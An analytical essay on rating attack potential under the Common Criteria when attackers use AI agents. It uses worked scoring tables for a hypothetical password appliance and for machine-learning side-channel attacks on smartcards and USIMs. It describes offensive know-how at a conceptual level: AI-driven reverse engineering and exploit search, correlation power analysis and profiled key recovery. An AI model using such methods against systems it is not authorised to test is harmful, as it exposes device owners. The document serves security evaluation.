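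Incident reports are generally a poor source for scores. Investigators see what an attacker left behind, but they seldom learn how many hours the work took or what the attacker already knew. They may find signs that a model wrote some of the code but be unable to tell whether a competent programmer would have needed the model. Most failed attempts go unrecorded, so the reports can't be used to estimate a success rate either.

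Google's annual M-Trends report estimates that the mean time from the disclosure of a vulnerability to its exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven days in the 2026 edition, so attackers now exploit the average vulnerability a week before a patch is available. This figure can't be used as the elapsed time in a rating, because it is counted from disclosure, while elapsed time covers the attacker's own work, including the search for the weakness. AI may be one reason for the fall, but the average alone can't separate its effect from other causes, such as more attackers looking for unknown flaws.

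The NCSC's assessment of the threat up to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and open sources, so outsiders can't check all of its evidence. The agency's annual review for 2026 calls it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attackers, but unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals (NCSC, *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). The NCSC defines phrases such as "highly likely" as ranges of probability.

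*Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, RUSI's account of a speech by the NCSC's chief executive at the London defence institute, reports that attackers will likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in legacy technology at scale by 2028. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that the agency added in November 2026 that Britain should prepare for such an attack within that time, and that China was probably the best equipped to carry one out. When AISI published the Zero Energy result, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

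These forecasts estimate likelihood, so they belong in the developer's risk assessment before the evaluation. None of them gives an evaluator hours or skill levels to enter in a table. Even in the risk assessment, the forecast about legacy technology should be applied cautiously, because old systems with known, unpatched flaws are easier targets than a product that has just passed a search for such flaws.

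## Rating an attack carried out with AI

No published standard has a rule for how an AI model's help should change an attack's score. Even if an evaluator knows that an AI agent finishes an attack in a week, the model's help could lower the points for time, expertise and inside knowledge, or add points for equipment. In March 2026 the committee that maintains the two Common Criteria standards had three AI projects under way, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF Nurnberg March 2026* (2026), but all three concern products that contain AI, not attackers who use it. Evaluators therefore have to extend the existing definitions to cover AI themselves, and the same product can pass or fail depending on how they do it.

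### One attack, by hand and with AI

Suppose a company sells an appliance that stores the passwords for an office's servers. In the appliance's Security Target, the company promises that only people with an administrator's account can read the passwords. An attacker buys one appliance, copies its software and looks for a flaw in how it handles remote requests.

To do this by hand, an expert needs up to three months and a description of the appliance's internal protocol, which the developer gives to partners under a non-disclosure agreement. An AI agent takes the software apart, reconstructs the protocol, and finds and tests the flaw within a week, including setup time. A proficient person runs the agent and discards its false findings.

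| Factor | By hand | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | up to three months: 10 | up to one week: 1 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | restricted: 3 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited, own copy: 0 | unlimited, own copy: 0 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | standard: 0 |
| Total | 19 | 4 |

These scores use the generic table. At 19 points, the attack requires Moderate attack potential, so the appliance can still meet AVA_VAN.3. The appliance fails at every level if the score is 4, because an attacker with Basic attack potential can carry out the attack. Time accounts for nine of the 15 points lost, and expertise and knowledge for three each.

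The inputs are invented. Tests on simulated networks make a speed-up of this size plausible for software, but nobody has measured one on a certified product. An evaluator could also have made several of the decisions in the right-hand column differently, including the zero for equipment.

### Elapsed time: does a thousand agents' hour count as an hour?

Elapsed time is the total time an attacker takes to find a possible flaw, develop the attack and carry it out. This most naturally means calendar time rather than hours of labour. If a thousand agents working in parallel finish in an hour, the elapsed time is one hour, which scores 0. An evaluator who added up the agents' hours would get 1,000 hours, or about 42 days, which scores 7.

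The calendar reading has a precedent in the methodology, which treats hundreds of PCs linked over the internet as specialised equipment and doesn't multiply the hours by the number of machines. By analogy, the thousand agents score 0 for time, and the capacity to run them counts as equipment, which for ENISA includes cloud and online services. In AISI's hardest test network, the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, a thousand agents would cost about $11,000 for the hour, close to the €10,000 line between standard and specialised equipment. The comparison is loose because ENISA's price bands are based on the purchase price of equipment, not the cost of running an attack.

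The one-hour estimate also has to be realistic. Agents can divide up a search through thousands of functions, but they can't carry out the fourth step of an attack before the third has worked. A laboratory that ran one agent for forty days therefore can't assume that a thousand agents would finish in a thousandth of the time. ENISA wants an estimate of the time an attacker would need, which may differ from the time the laboratory spent, and accepts its longest time rating only if analysis or measurements support the extrapolation. An estimate for a large team of agents should have the same support. For example, the laboratory could run ten agents and then a hundred to measure how quickly the gains shrink.

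Unreliable agents take longer too. If an agent needs two days per run and succeeds in three runs out of ten, an attacker needs 3.3 runs on average, or just under a week. That elapsed time still scores 1. An attacker who owns the appliance loses only time when a run fails, and can avoid most of the delay by starting all the runs at once.

### Window of opportunity

The appliance scores 0 for access either way, because the attacker works on a private copy. When the work has to happen on a live system, speed also affects the access score. An attack that needs five weeks of risky access scores 7 for time and 10 for a "difficult" window. If an agent does the same work in an afternoon, those scores fall to 0 and 1, so the speed-up removes 16 points in total.

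The evaluator can lower both the elapsed time and window of opportunity scores without double counting, since the first measures how long the attacker works and the second measures how long the attacker is exposed. But the evaluator should lower the window score only for work that AI shortens on the live system. If the agent saves five weeks of preparation at home and the final break-in still takes a day, the window score stays the same.

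Speed matters most where the table's entry is "none", as it is for a two-week attack on a key that the owner changes every week. If an agent can finish in three days, the attack needs a score, possibly a low one. Running many agents can have the opposite effect. A thousand agents sending requests to one server are easier to notice than one person, so they may score more points here even though the convention gives them a zero for time.

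### Expertise: the person's or the agent's?

The table can be read as scoring either all the skill the attack requires, including any the AI supplies, or only the skill the human attacker still needs. On the first reading, the appliance attack keeps its 6 points for an expert, because a person or an AI has to devise it. On the second reading, those 6 points drop to 3.

ENISA's definitions for smartcards favour the second reading, though they were written for human attackers. A proficient attacker follows existing procedures or operates off-the-shelf tools with a manual. An expert can also invent and adapt attacks. ENISA adds that the ability to operate a tool can be enough to place somebody at either level. For example, operating a focused ion beam, which cuts and rewires a chip, takes an expert even when the attack is simple and well described. The evaluator can therefore rate expertise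 by how hard the agent is to operate. If the agent needs somebody to pick targets and recognise false findings, that person is rated proficient, even if the agent's own work would have taken a human expert.

The same document contains an argument for the first reading. ENISA notes that some laboratory equipment is so hard to use that attackers hire its operator too, and says that evaluators must then consider the operator under expertise. An AI agent is a bit like a machine that comes with its operator, but the two differ in supply. Expertise earns points because few people have it, and a human operator can work for only one customer at a time. If anyone can rent an agent for a few hundred dollars, its skill is no longer scarce, and 6 points would overstate how hard the attack is.

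How low the score can go depends on the evidence. In the experiment by Basque and colleagues, novices with an assistant matched experts at understanding programs, but many of those novices had some training, so the result supports a rating of "proficient" better than "layman". The gains were also smaller on unfamiliar code, so an evaluator should hesitate before assuming that a model can replace someone who knows an unusual product well.

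### Knowledge of the TOE: does reverse engineering make it public?

The protocol description is still classed as restricted however good AI becomes at reverse engineering, because the class depends on how the developer protects the document. Better reverse engineering can change whether the attack needs it.

Suppose that an expert could attack the appliance without the protocol description, but would need six months. That attack scores 17 for time and 6 for expertise, for a total of 23. The attack with the document scores 19, and the evaluator uses this lower figure because one successful attack is enough to defeat a claim. With AI, the attack without the document takes a week and scores 4. The attacker no longer needs the document, even though it is as well protected as before. The evaluator should therefore rate the attack both with and without the document, and rate the time and skill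 needed for any reverse engineering separately.

This may already be happening. Two officials from Italy's national cybersecurity agency spoke about AI and certification at the 2026 International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC). Their abstract, *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products*, describes attackers who use AI to compare a program before and after a security patch, which takes minutes and helps them discover new vulnerabilities. The abstract has no measurements, but if it is right, publishing a patch reveals a good deal about the product.

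A lot of points can depend on this factor. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec (2025), in *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity*, describe how their Polish laboratory rated an attack on software that authorises remote electronic signatures. They used the points of CSPN, a French certification scheme for software:

| Factor | Rating | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | more than one month | 7 |
| Expertise | multiple experts | 8 |
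| Knowledge | critical | 11 |
| Access | easy | 1 |
| Equipment | specialised software | 2 |
| Total | | 29 |

The rating includes the 11 points because the evaluators read the source code to look for weaknesses. If an attacker with AI could find the same weakness in the compiled program in about the same time, the total would fall to 18. Under the generic bands, the rating would then drop from above the High band to the Moderate band.

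Reverse engineering requires access to the code. An attacker can copy the appliance's software, but may be unable to extract the code from a smartcard, and an online service runs on computers the attacker doesn't control. Analysing a program also can't reveal information the developer keeps elsewhere, such as a secret test key held at the factory. In these cases, the rating should keep the points for restricted, sensitive or critical knowledge.

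### Equipment: is a restricted model standard?

A model that anyone can download or rent seems to count as standard equipment. CEM:2022, the Common Criteria evaluation methodology, already warns that sophisticated attack tools on the internet may substantially raise an attacker's potential, and a public model is an unusually general example of such a tool. The evaluator still has to check that the public version will help, because a model that refuses the task isn't equipment for the attack, and AISI's strongest results came from models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

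CERT-EU notes that Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public in April 2026. A model available only to selected organisations is cheap by ENISA's price bands, since an hour of use costs far less than €10,000. But ENISA also considers availability, and its definition of bespoke equipment includes equipment so specialised that its distribution is controlled. The model is therefore bespoke on availability and scores 7 in the generic table.

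Availability is a better guide than price for rating a restricted model. The price bands suit microscopes and lasers, which are scarce mainly because they are expensive. A restricted model is scarce because its developer limits access, which an attacker can't buy even with a large budget. "Specialised", at 4 points, would suit a model with looser restrictions, such as one that a company can use after a background check. ENISA allows evaluators to reconsider a bespoke rating when attackers can rent the equipment, and the same should apply if people start reselling access to a restricted model.

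AISI estimates that models anyone can download trail closed ones by four to seven months, so the 7 points for a bespoke rating of this kind could stop applying well before a certificate expires.

The agent's software needs a rating as well as the model, because a public model may be of little use until specialists have built software around it that runs tools, keeps notes and checks results. If that software is also public, it adds nothing to the score. If the laboratory built it in-house, the score should reflect how hard the attack would be for somebody outside the laboratory, as ENISA advises for laboratories' own attack procedures.

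### Avoiding double counting

If an attacker writes complex software during the identification phase and it cannot be bought, ENISA lets the evaluator rate it as bespoke equipment or count the time and expertise that went into it, but not both. The software adds no further points in the exploitation phase.

The Polish rating is an example of this overlap. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec justify the 8 points for multiple experts by the complex software the attack required, then give 2 more for specialised software with a remark that refers back to expertise. They were using French points, so ENISA's rule did not bind them, and the total would be above 25 without the extra 2. The overlap can be much larger with AI. An evaluator would add 13 points for one piece of software by giving the appliance attack 6 points for the agent's expert skill and 7 for a bespoke model.

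Under the convention that best fits the existing rules, the evaluator gives no points for the AI system's capability. The evaluator scores the calendar time, the skill the human still needs and the inside information the attack still requires. Equipment points reflect only how hard the AI system is to obtain. If the attacker builds the system, the evaluator counts either the building work or the finished tool. CEM:2022 already requires the final report to list the value of each factor for every vulnerability, so the evaluator could state this choice there for a second laboratory to check.

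### How the verdict changes with the convention

The table below applies different conventions to the appliance. The attack takes one week in every row except the first.

| Convention | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Equipment | Total | Highest AVA_VAN level the product can meet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By hand | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 19 | 3 |
| AI only shortens the time | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
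| AI also replaces skill and inside knowledge, standard equipment | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | none |
| The same, specialised equipment | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 8 | none |
| The same, bespoke equipment | 1 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 11 | 2 |
| AI's skill scored as an expert's and the model as bespoke | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 3 |

The last row counts the AI twice and returns the product to AVA_VAN.3, the level it had when the attack used no AI. A developer who disputes the rating has a strong incentive to argue for that row.

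Between "specialised" and "bespoke" equipment, one point can change the verdict. Evaluators may choose values between two entries, so a model that is fairly hard to obtain could score 5 or 6 for equipment. With a 5, the total is 9 and the product fails at every AVA_VAN level, but with a 6, the total is 10 and the product can meet AVA_VAN.2. The total of 8 for specialised equipment is also a little odd, because it rates the attack as Basic even though a Basic attacker is considered unlikely to need specialist equipment under the Common Criteria.

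Disagreement about knowledge has a similar effect. If the evaluator isn't convinced that the agent can reconstruct the protocol and keeps the 3 points, the totals for standard, specialised and bespoke equipment become 7, 11 and 14. The product fails at every level with 7 points, meets AVA_VAN.2 with 11 and meets AVA_VAN.3 with 14. The laboratory can settle this disagreement, at least, by giving the agent the software without the document and seeing how far it gets.

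A rating shouldn't keep points for obstacles that attackers no longer face, even though the lower totals could make certification useless. If a public model reduces most software attacks to 4 points, hardly any software product will meet even AVA_VAN.1. A better objection to the lower totals is that they rest on estimates of what an agent *could* do. A laboratory that claims an agent can carry out an attack in a week should be able to show the run, or at least a comparable one.

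### GlobalPlatform's criticisms of the smartcard table

The smartcard table raises further problems because laboratories also use it for software. GlobalPlatform, an industry association that writes specifications for secure chips and devices, has a group of attack experts working on an alternative. The group's chair, O'Donoghue, described the difficulties in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (May 2026). The group plans a catalogue of hardware and software attacks, a rating method that suits software, and a process for assessing large amounts of code in limited time.

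Much of the criticism concerns trusted execution environments (TEEs), isolated areas of a processor that run sensitive code apart from the main operating system. Smartcards often share a secret key, so extracting it from one card can compromise a whole class of cards. A device with a TEE usually has its own key, so extracting it compromises only that device. The more serious threat is a method that works easily on many devices. Attackers are also more likely to reach such devices over a network than in a laboratory, so the number of samples and the effort of opening the chip's package are largely irrelevant. Unlike many smartcards, connected devices also receive regular patches. O'Donoghue says people use the smartcard table anyway because there are few accepted alternatives.

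The exploitation column does not account for how many times an attacker can repeat an attack, which matters more when the attacker uses AI. An agent that can repeat an attack on ten thousand devices overnight gets the same score as a person who can repeat it once.

O'Donoghue uses ENISA's price bands for equipment, with limits of €10,000 and €200,000, but distinguishes software tooling from hardware equipment. The bands fit software badly because many good analysis tools are free, and nearly every AI model would be rated standard on price alone.

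Scoring the appliance in both systems shows how much the choice of table matters. In the smartcard table, the attack by hand scores 13 for identification: 5 for time, 5 for an expert, 2 for restricted knowledge and 1 for standard equipment. Exploitation scores 4, assuming a proficient person can run the finished script in under an hour with standard equipment. This score is the same in every column because the script works without the AI model.

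| | By hand | AI, standard | AI, specialised | AI, bespoke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smartcard table: identification | 13 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Smartcard table: exploitation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Smartcard table: total | 17 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Highest AVA_VAN level, smartcard table | 2 | none | none | none |
| Generic table: total | 19 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Highest AVA_VAN level, generic table | 3 | none | none | 2 |

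The appliance fares worse under the smartcard table, even without AI. The table's bands allow for the resources needed to repeat a physical attack, but repeating a software attack takes almost none. ENISA also says that using bespoke equipment should lead to at least a Moderate rating, which takes 25 points in this table, and the attack with a bespoke model scores 13. An evaluator would have to raise the result substantially or conclude that a restricted model isn't bespoke, so this classification can outweigh everything else in the rating.

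### Scores for an attack with several steps

According to O'Donoghue, the smartcard method also hardly accounts for multi-part attacks, although almost every known remote attack on a TEE combines several vulnerabilities. His example is an attack on Qualcomm's TEE that used four. Each vulnerability on its own scored 6 to 8 points for identification, with one expert, one sample, standard equipment and up to a week or a month of work. ENISA's table gives 8 points for a full week with those inputs and 9 for a month, so the top of the published range looks slightly low.

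ENISA tells evaluators to calculate the score once for the whole attack rather than add the scores of the four steps, which would give 24 to 32 points before exploitation. The same expert and computer serve for every step, so only the time accumulates. Identification scores 9 points if the four steps take four weeks and 11 if they take four months. Exploitation adds 4 points, as for the appliance, so the whole attack scores 13 to 15. This is barely more than one of the four vulnerabilities would score alone, and it gets no rating under the smartcard bands.

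The generic table separates the cases better because it gives time more weight. With public knowledge and free access, the same chain scores 10 if it takes four weeks and 19 if it takes four months. An agent that cuts the work from four months to four weeks therefore lowers the score by 9 points in the generic table, but by only 2 in the smartcard table. Neither figure reflects what may be the agent's main contribution, finding four flaws that work together when most flaws on their own cause nothing worse than a crash.

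O'Donoghue lists "Agentic AI (new topic)" under the time needed to find a vulnerability and build an attack, but doesn't say how to score it. In the entry just above it on the slide, he asks whether reverse engineering could count as time, so that an attacker would need no knowledge of the TOE, and remarks that this isn't quite how Common Criteria works. For the appliance, that change would settle the argument over the 3 points for restricted knowledge. He also divides expertise into general skill in software analysis and experience with the particular type of product. Scoring the two separately would help in rating attacks that use AI, since a model may supply plenty of general skill but little experience with the product type.

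His draft levels for software attacks would be harder to apply. The lowest level assumes little expertise, limited time and public tools. The middle level assumes significant expertise, limited time and adapted tools, and the highest assumes high expertise and significant time. These combinations suit human attackers, who usually need a long time for a deep analysis. An agent that does the same analysis in two days combines the expertise of the highest level with the time of the lowest.

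### The 2026 Common Criteria conference

A few months later, on 1 October 2026, an hour-long panel at the ICCC in Rome, the scheme's main conference, discussed the risks and opportunities of AI in security evaluation. The abstract, ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, lists the calculation of attack potential among the things AI is reshaping, along with evaluation methods and assurance activities. It doesn't suggest how the calculation should change. The risks it mentions are on the evaluator's side: data protection, unreliable AI-assisted analysis, and evaluators losing their skills.

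Tiziano Inzerilli, who coordinates Italy's certification body, led the panel, according to the conference agenda (ICCC, 2026). The panellists were Mirko Malacario of Italy's cybersecurity agency, Yi Mao of the evaluation laboratory atsec, Dan O'Loughlin of Qualcomm, and Naruki Kai, who edits ISO/IEC 25959, the planned standard for scoring attacks on image recognition. The panel represented certifiers, laboratories and developers, who would all have to accept a convention for rating AI help. Judging by their titles, most of the other AI talks at the conference were about AI tools for laboratories and developers, or about certifying products that contain AI.

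A convention could come from a group working on software evaluation under the EUCC. ICCC's *Technical Domain Software* (2026) lists the group's subjects as attack methods, attack potential and minimum tooling, and mentions projects related to AI. The group wants software to be able to receive mutually recognised certificates at AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) supports the work and expects AI to affect the search for vulnerabilities, according to another ICCC abstract. Minimum tooling may be the most useful of the three subjects. If the group lists the AI systems that every laboratory must assume an attacker has, those systems become standard equipment by agreement, and laboratories no longer have to decide case by case.

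### Graph of Effort

Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß (2025), in *Graph of Effort*, score the AI help separately by estimating how much effort it would take an attacker to use AI against a known vulnerability. Their method divides the attack into four steps: finding victims, preparing the malicious input, delivering it and triggering it. For each step, the analyst answers up to three yes-or-no questions, stopping at the first yes.

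| Question | Score if yes |
| --- | --- |
| Does a ready-to-use AI tool or model exist for this step? | 0 |
| If not, does a dataset or training setup exist for making one? | 1 |
| If not, can the attacker generate training data automatically? | 2 |
| None of these | 3 |

The overall score is the lowest score of any step, so a 0 means AI can easily help with at least one step of the attack. The analyst may leave out steps that don't matter. Mehra and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions to avoid arguments about what counts as "medium" effort. They assume the attacker has unlimited resources and good AI skills, to avoid underestimating attackers.

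The first of two examples is a flaw in service-desk software that lets an attacker insert database commands through the login page. Finding victims scores 2, because no ready-made tool exists but a web crawler could collect training data. A language model can write and send the malicious request, so preparation and delivery both score 0. Triggering isn't scored because it needs no separate action. The result is min(2, 0, 0) = 0.

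The second is a flaw in a network switch that lets a logged-in user crash it with a single command. Finding victims scores 3, because such switches are seldom visible from the internet, and the analyst leaves out the other three steps. The flaw therefore scores 3 overall, and Mehra and colleagues conclude that attackers are unlikely to use AI on it. That score depends on leaving out the triggering step, which they skip because an ordinary script would do the job better than AI. But they say elsewhere that easy rule-based automation counts as a yes to the first question. The triggering step would then score 0, and so would the whole flaw.

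For the password appliance, finding offices that own one might score 2, as in the service-desk example. A general-purpose model can write and send the malicious request, so preparation and delivery score 0, and the overall score is 0. The overall score stays the same whether the model is standard, specialised or bespoke, because the assumed attacker has access to everything. It would also be 0 if every real attacker worked by hand, since the score reflects only whether AI could help. Totals of 4, 8, 11 and 19 in the generic table therefore all correspond to a score of 0 under this method.

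Graph of Effort also starts too late for an evaluator. It assumes that the vulnerability has already been published, so its first step is finding victims. Most of the three months that the appliance attack takes by hand would go into finding the flaw and understanding the protocol, and the method has no step for either.

Taking the lowest score makes sense for a warning, but much less for a measure of effort. An attack is only as easy as its hardest necessary step, so a model that writes one request in a second doesn't help much if another step takes a year. Mehra and colleagues allow analysts to use a weighted average instead. The highest score would be closer to attack potential, and would give the appliance 2. General-purpose agents have also made the scale less useful since 2025. Two of the three questions are about training a model, which few attackers now need to do, and the answer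 to the first question is yes for more and more steps that involve only a computer.

The method was meant for a different purpose, deciding which known vulnerabilities to deal with first. An organisation with hundreds of them could combine the score with CVSS and give priority to severe flaws that AI makes easy to exploit. It might, for instance, limit how many requests a login page accepts. Mehra and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether flaws with low scores attract more AI-assisted attacks.

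## Rating side-channel attacks that use machine learning

Evaluation laboratories have trained neural networks to attack smartcards since at least 2019, and ENISA's smartcard document has rules for rating such attacks. Those rules are the best available precedent for scoring AI assistance in attacks, although the network performs one step of an attack that a person has planned.

### How a side-channel attack recovers a key

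A chip's power consumption and electromagnetic radiation vary slightly with the data it is processing. A side-channel attack uses these variations to work out a secret without breaking the encryption mathematically. The attacker makes the chip encrypt something and records its power consumption during the encryption. Each recording is called a trace.

For example, a chip running AES, a widely used encryption standard, combines each byte of the input with one byte of the key early in the calculation and looks up the result in a fixed table. An attacker who knows the input can calculate the table output for each of the 256 possible values of the key byte, then predict the power consumption from the number of 1 bits in that output. The guess whose predictions best match the traces is probably right. This method, called correlation power analysis, requires 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses for a 16-byte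 key, whereas there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

Chip makers defend against side-channel attacks in several ways. Masking splits each secret value into random shares, so the attacker has to learn all of them. Clock jitter shifts when each operation happens, so the traces no longer line up. According to *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (2025), a direct attack on a real-world target may need millions of traces.

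A profiled attack needs far fewer traces from the victim, because the attacker prepares on another copy of the device. In the profiling phase, the attacker uses a copy whose key is known, records thousands of traces and labels each one with the value the chip was handling. From these the attacker builds a model that gives the probability of each value for a new trace. In the attack phase, the attacker records traces *t*₁, *t*₂, … from the victim's device with known inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, … and gives each possible key byte *k* a score:

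score(*k*) = Σⱼ log *p*( *S*(*x*ⱼ ⊕ *k*) | *t*ⱼ )

Here *S* is the lookup table, ⊕ combines the input byte with the key byte, and *p* comes from the model. The attack selects the key byte with the highest score. Each extra trace adds a term, so even a model only slightly better than chance eventually finds the key.

### What the neural network replaces

The classical version is the template attack, which assumes that the measurements for each secret value follow a Gaussian distribution. *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (2025) explains that the attack's computing time grows with nearly the cube of the number of measurement points. A trace can have tens of thousands of points, so the attacker first has to use simple statistics and knowledge of the implementation to pick out the few that seem to leak.

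| Step | Template attack | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record labelled traces from a device with a known key | necessary | necessary |
| Line up the traces | the attacker does it | optional, but it helps |
| Choose the points that leak | the attacker selects a few | the network can take the whole trace |
| Model how power depends on the secret value | one Gaussian per value | learned, with no assumed distribution |
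| Record traces from the victim | necessary | necessary |
| Combine the traces into a key | add up the scores | add up the scores |

The network automates the middle steps of the attack. A person still chooses which value in the calculation to target, sets up the measurements, finds the encryption in the trace and chooses the network's design. BSI's *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cryptography* reports that the best results generally come from combining machine learning with expert knowledge of where a system might leak.

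### Neural networks against classical statistics

Brisfors, Forsmark and Dubrova attacked a commercial USIM, the card that identifies a phone to its network, in *How Deep Learning Helps Compromising USIM?* (2020). They trained neural networks on one card and used them to attack another of the same type, in two stages that targeted successive rounds of AES. The networks needed at most 10 traces in the first stage and 20 in the second, after training on 35,500 traces per stage. Correlation needed about 300 traces in the first stage. The card can't have been well masked, because plain correlation worked on it.

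*Deep Learning to Evaluate Secure RSA Implementations* (Carbone, Conin and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on a harder target, an RSA implementation running on a certified smartcard chip. The researchers came from evaluation laboratories, a research institute and the French cybersecurity agency. The software randomised the message, the modulus and the secret exponent on every run. Because the randomised exponent is different each time, an attacker has to read more than 90% of its bits from a single trace. With 201,600 training patterns from one card, the best template attack read 83.4% of the bits correctly on another card and the best neural network read 99.31%, which is about 181 errors against about 8 in 1,088 bits. Known methods can correct the network's remaining errors if the attacker repeats the measurement on 15 runs.

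The network turned a failed attack into a successful one, but other kinds of machine learning nearly matched it. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels a new measurement like the most similar ones in the training set, reached 98.7%. Carbone and colleagues had already aligned the traces for this comparison and cut each pattern to nine points, which removed much of the work a network can save the attacker. In a separate attack using electromagnetic measurements, they trained on 750,000 patterns from three cards. The network reached 99.91% on aligned traces and 97.7% without the last alignment steps, although most of the network designs they first tried on the unaligned traces stayed below 90%.

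The chip was certified outside the European scheme, and the programmers had deliberately left out countermeasures against the two weaknesses the attack used. Carbone and colleagues say that certified coprocessors usually leak much less.

More recent work has focused on ASCAD, a public collection of measurements from a masked AES implementation on a simple 8-bit microcontroller. In *Machine Learning-Based AES Key Recovery via Side-Channel Analysis on the ASCAD Dataset* (2025), a neural network needed short, preselected sections of about 65 traces to recover a key byte. *A Simple Transformer Pipeline for Full-Key Side-Channel Attacks on Uncropped Datasets* (Gammell and Roy, 2026) used full traces and a standard transformer, the type of network behind language models. The transformer needed an average of 1.01 traces per masked byte when the key was fixed and 1.001 when it varied. A training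 run took at most 3.34 hours on one graphics card.

This simple kind of masking therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can train on a copy. The result is weaker evidence of an advantage over classical statistics, because Gammell and Roy compare their network only with other neural networks. The 3.34 hours also exclude the time spent recording the traces and searching for good settings. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Karayalcin, Krcek and Picek (2025) found that published results are difficult to reproduce in full, so a laboratory whose network fails to find a key has only weak evidence that the card is safe.

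### How the smartcard document scores machine learning

ENISA lists machine learning among the profiled attacks in its attack catalogue, warns that it can defeat implementations that resist unprofiled attacks, and calls it particularly suited to RSA and other public-key algorithms. Evaluators must consider every attack in the catalogue but needn't carry out all of them. BSI's side-channel evaluation documents include a separate guideline on resistance to machine-learning attacks. But the smartcard table has no row for machine learning, and evaluators give no points for the neural network's ability, so they score these attacks with the ordinary factors.

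*Elapsed time* includes training, which belongs to identification because the trained network goes into the script. The smartcard document doesn't specify how to count the hours when a computer runs overnight. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), written for larger devices such as payment terminals and tachographs, counts hours of labour, with eight to a day and 40 to a week, and divides unattended time by three. Under this rule, Gammell and Roy's longest training run would count as 1.1 hours. A week of continuous training would count as 56 hours, which is more than a working week and scores 3 points for identification instead of 2.

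The *Expertise* rating depends on how much the attacker has to adapt existing tools. Gammell and Roy have published their code and trained networks, and Meier, Valencia and colleagues released a Python package with many such attacks in *Taking AI-Based Side-Channel Attacks to a New Dimension* (2025). A proficient person could use these on a similar chip. Carbone and colleagues warn that a network design that works on one device probably won't work unchanged on another, so a different chip may still require an expert.

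*Equipment* often scores few points. Signal analysis tools, low-end oscilloscopes and graphics cards count as standard, while high-end oscilloscopes and electromagnetic measuring stations count as specialised. The score for *access* depends on the number of cards, not traces, so 35,500 traces from one card score 0. An attack using a neural network that needs 10 traces scores lower than a correlation attack that needs 300 only if the difference moves *elapsed time* into another interval.

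### Samples with known secrets

Any profiled attack needs a device whose key the attacker knows. If users can set the key, the attacker can buy a card and choose its key, so the row for known secrets scores 0. Otherwise the row scores 2, 5 or 9, depending on how well the developer protects the secret. If even the developer can't learn the key, for example because the chip generates it internally, the entry is "not practical".

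The usual comparison of totals with and without the special sample is hard to apply to supervised learning, because training can't start without labelled traces. ENISA discards the sample's points and treats the whole attack as not practical if the attack is impossible without the sample, the sample isn't public, and the developer formally states that users can't reach the function the evaluator used. The product then gets a High rating against that attack.

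The main check on this is whether a suitable "sibling product" exists, meaning a product on the market that resembles the TOE but has fewer protections or more functions. If one does, the evaluator must lower the points, because an attacker might train a model on the sibling and then attack the TOE. If anyone can buy the sibling but nobody has publicly identified it as a substitute, the evaluator scores the row 2.

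### The USIM attack with and without the network

Brisfors and colleagues don't report working times, so the ratings below use assumed times of one second per trace, less than a week to develop the correlation attack and less than a month to develop the neural networks. Collecting the 71,000 training traces alone would take about 20 hours, and the neural-network attack uses a separate network for each of the 16 bytes in each stage. The first column is for an earlier correlation attack on the same type of card, which used 4,000 traces. Brisfors and colleagues say that such attacks required high-quality oscilloscopes, while their own measuring equipment cost less than $1,000.

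| Factor | Earlier correlation attack | Correlation with the cheap kit | Neural network with the cheap kit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identification: time | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Identification: expertise | expert: 5 | expert: 5 | expert: 5 |
| Identification: equipment | specialised: 3 | standard: 1 | standard: 1 |
| Identification: known secrets | not required: 0 | not required: 0 | public: 0 |
| Exploitation: time | over an hour: 3 | under an hour: 0 | under an hour: 0 |
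| Exploitation: expertise | proficient: 2 | proficient: 2 | proficient: 2 |
| Exploitation: equipment | specialised: 4 | standard: 2 | standard: 2 |
| Total | 19 | 12 | 13 |
| Highest AVA_VAN level | 2 | none | none |

Knowledge of the TOE and access to it both score 0 throughout. The row for known secrets also scores 0 for the network, because users can reprogram these cards with their own keys.

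The neural-network attack scores 6 points less than the earlier attack, and the card would lose its certificate. The whole drop comes from cheaper equipment and fewer traces, which also lower the score for correlation. With the same equipment, correlation scores 12, a point less than the network, because it needs no training. Brisfors and colleagues also say that deep learning reduces the skill required, provided that the attacker has the trained network and all the scripts. But ENISA assumes a finished script for every attack in the exploitation phase, so correlation gets the same reduction.

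The network would matter more on a card whose masking defeats correlation analysis. Suppose such a card is otherwise identical and training takes the same effort. If users can set the key, the attack scores 13 and the card gets no rating. If only the developer can set it, the attack scores 15, 18 or 22, depending on how strictly the developer controls the samples, and with the developer's formal statement the rating becomes High. The same network on the same chip can therefore result in no certificate or in AVA_VAN.5, depending on who can obtain a training device.

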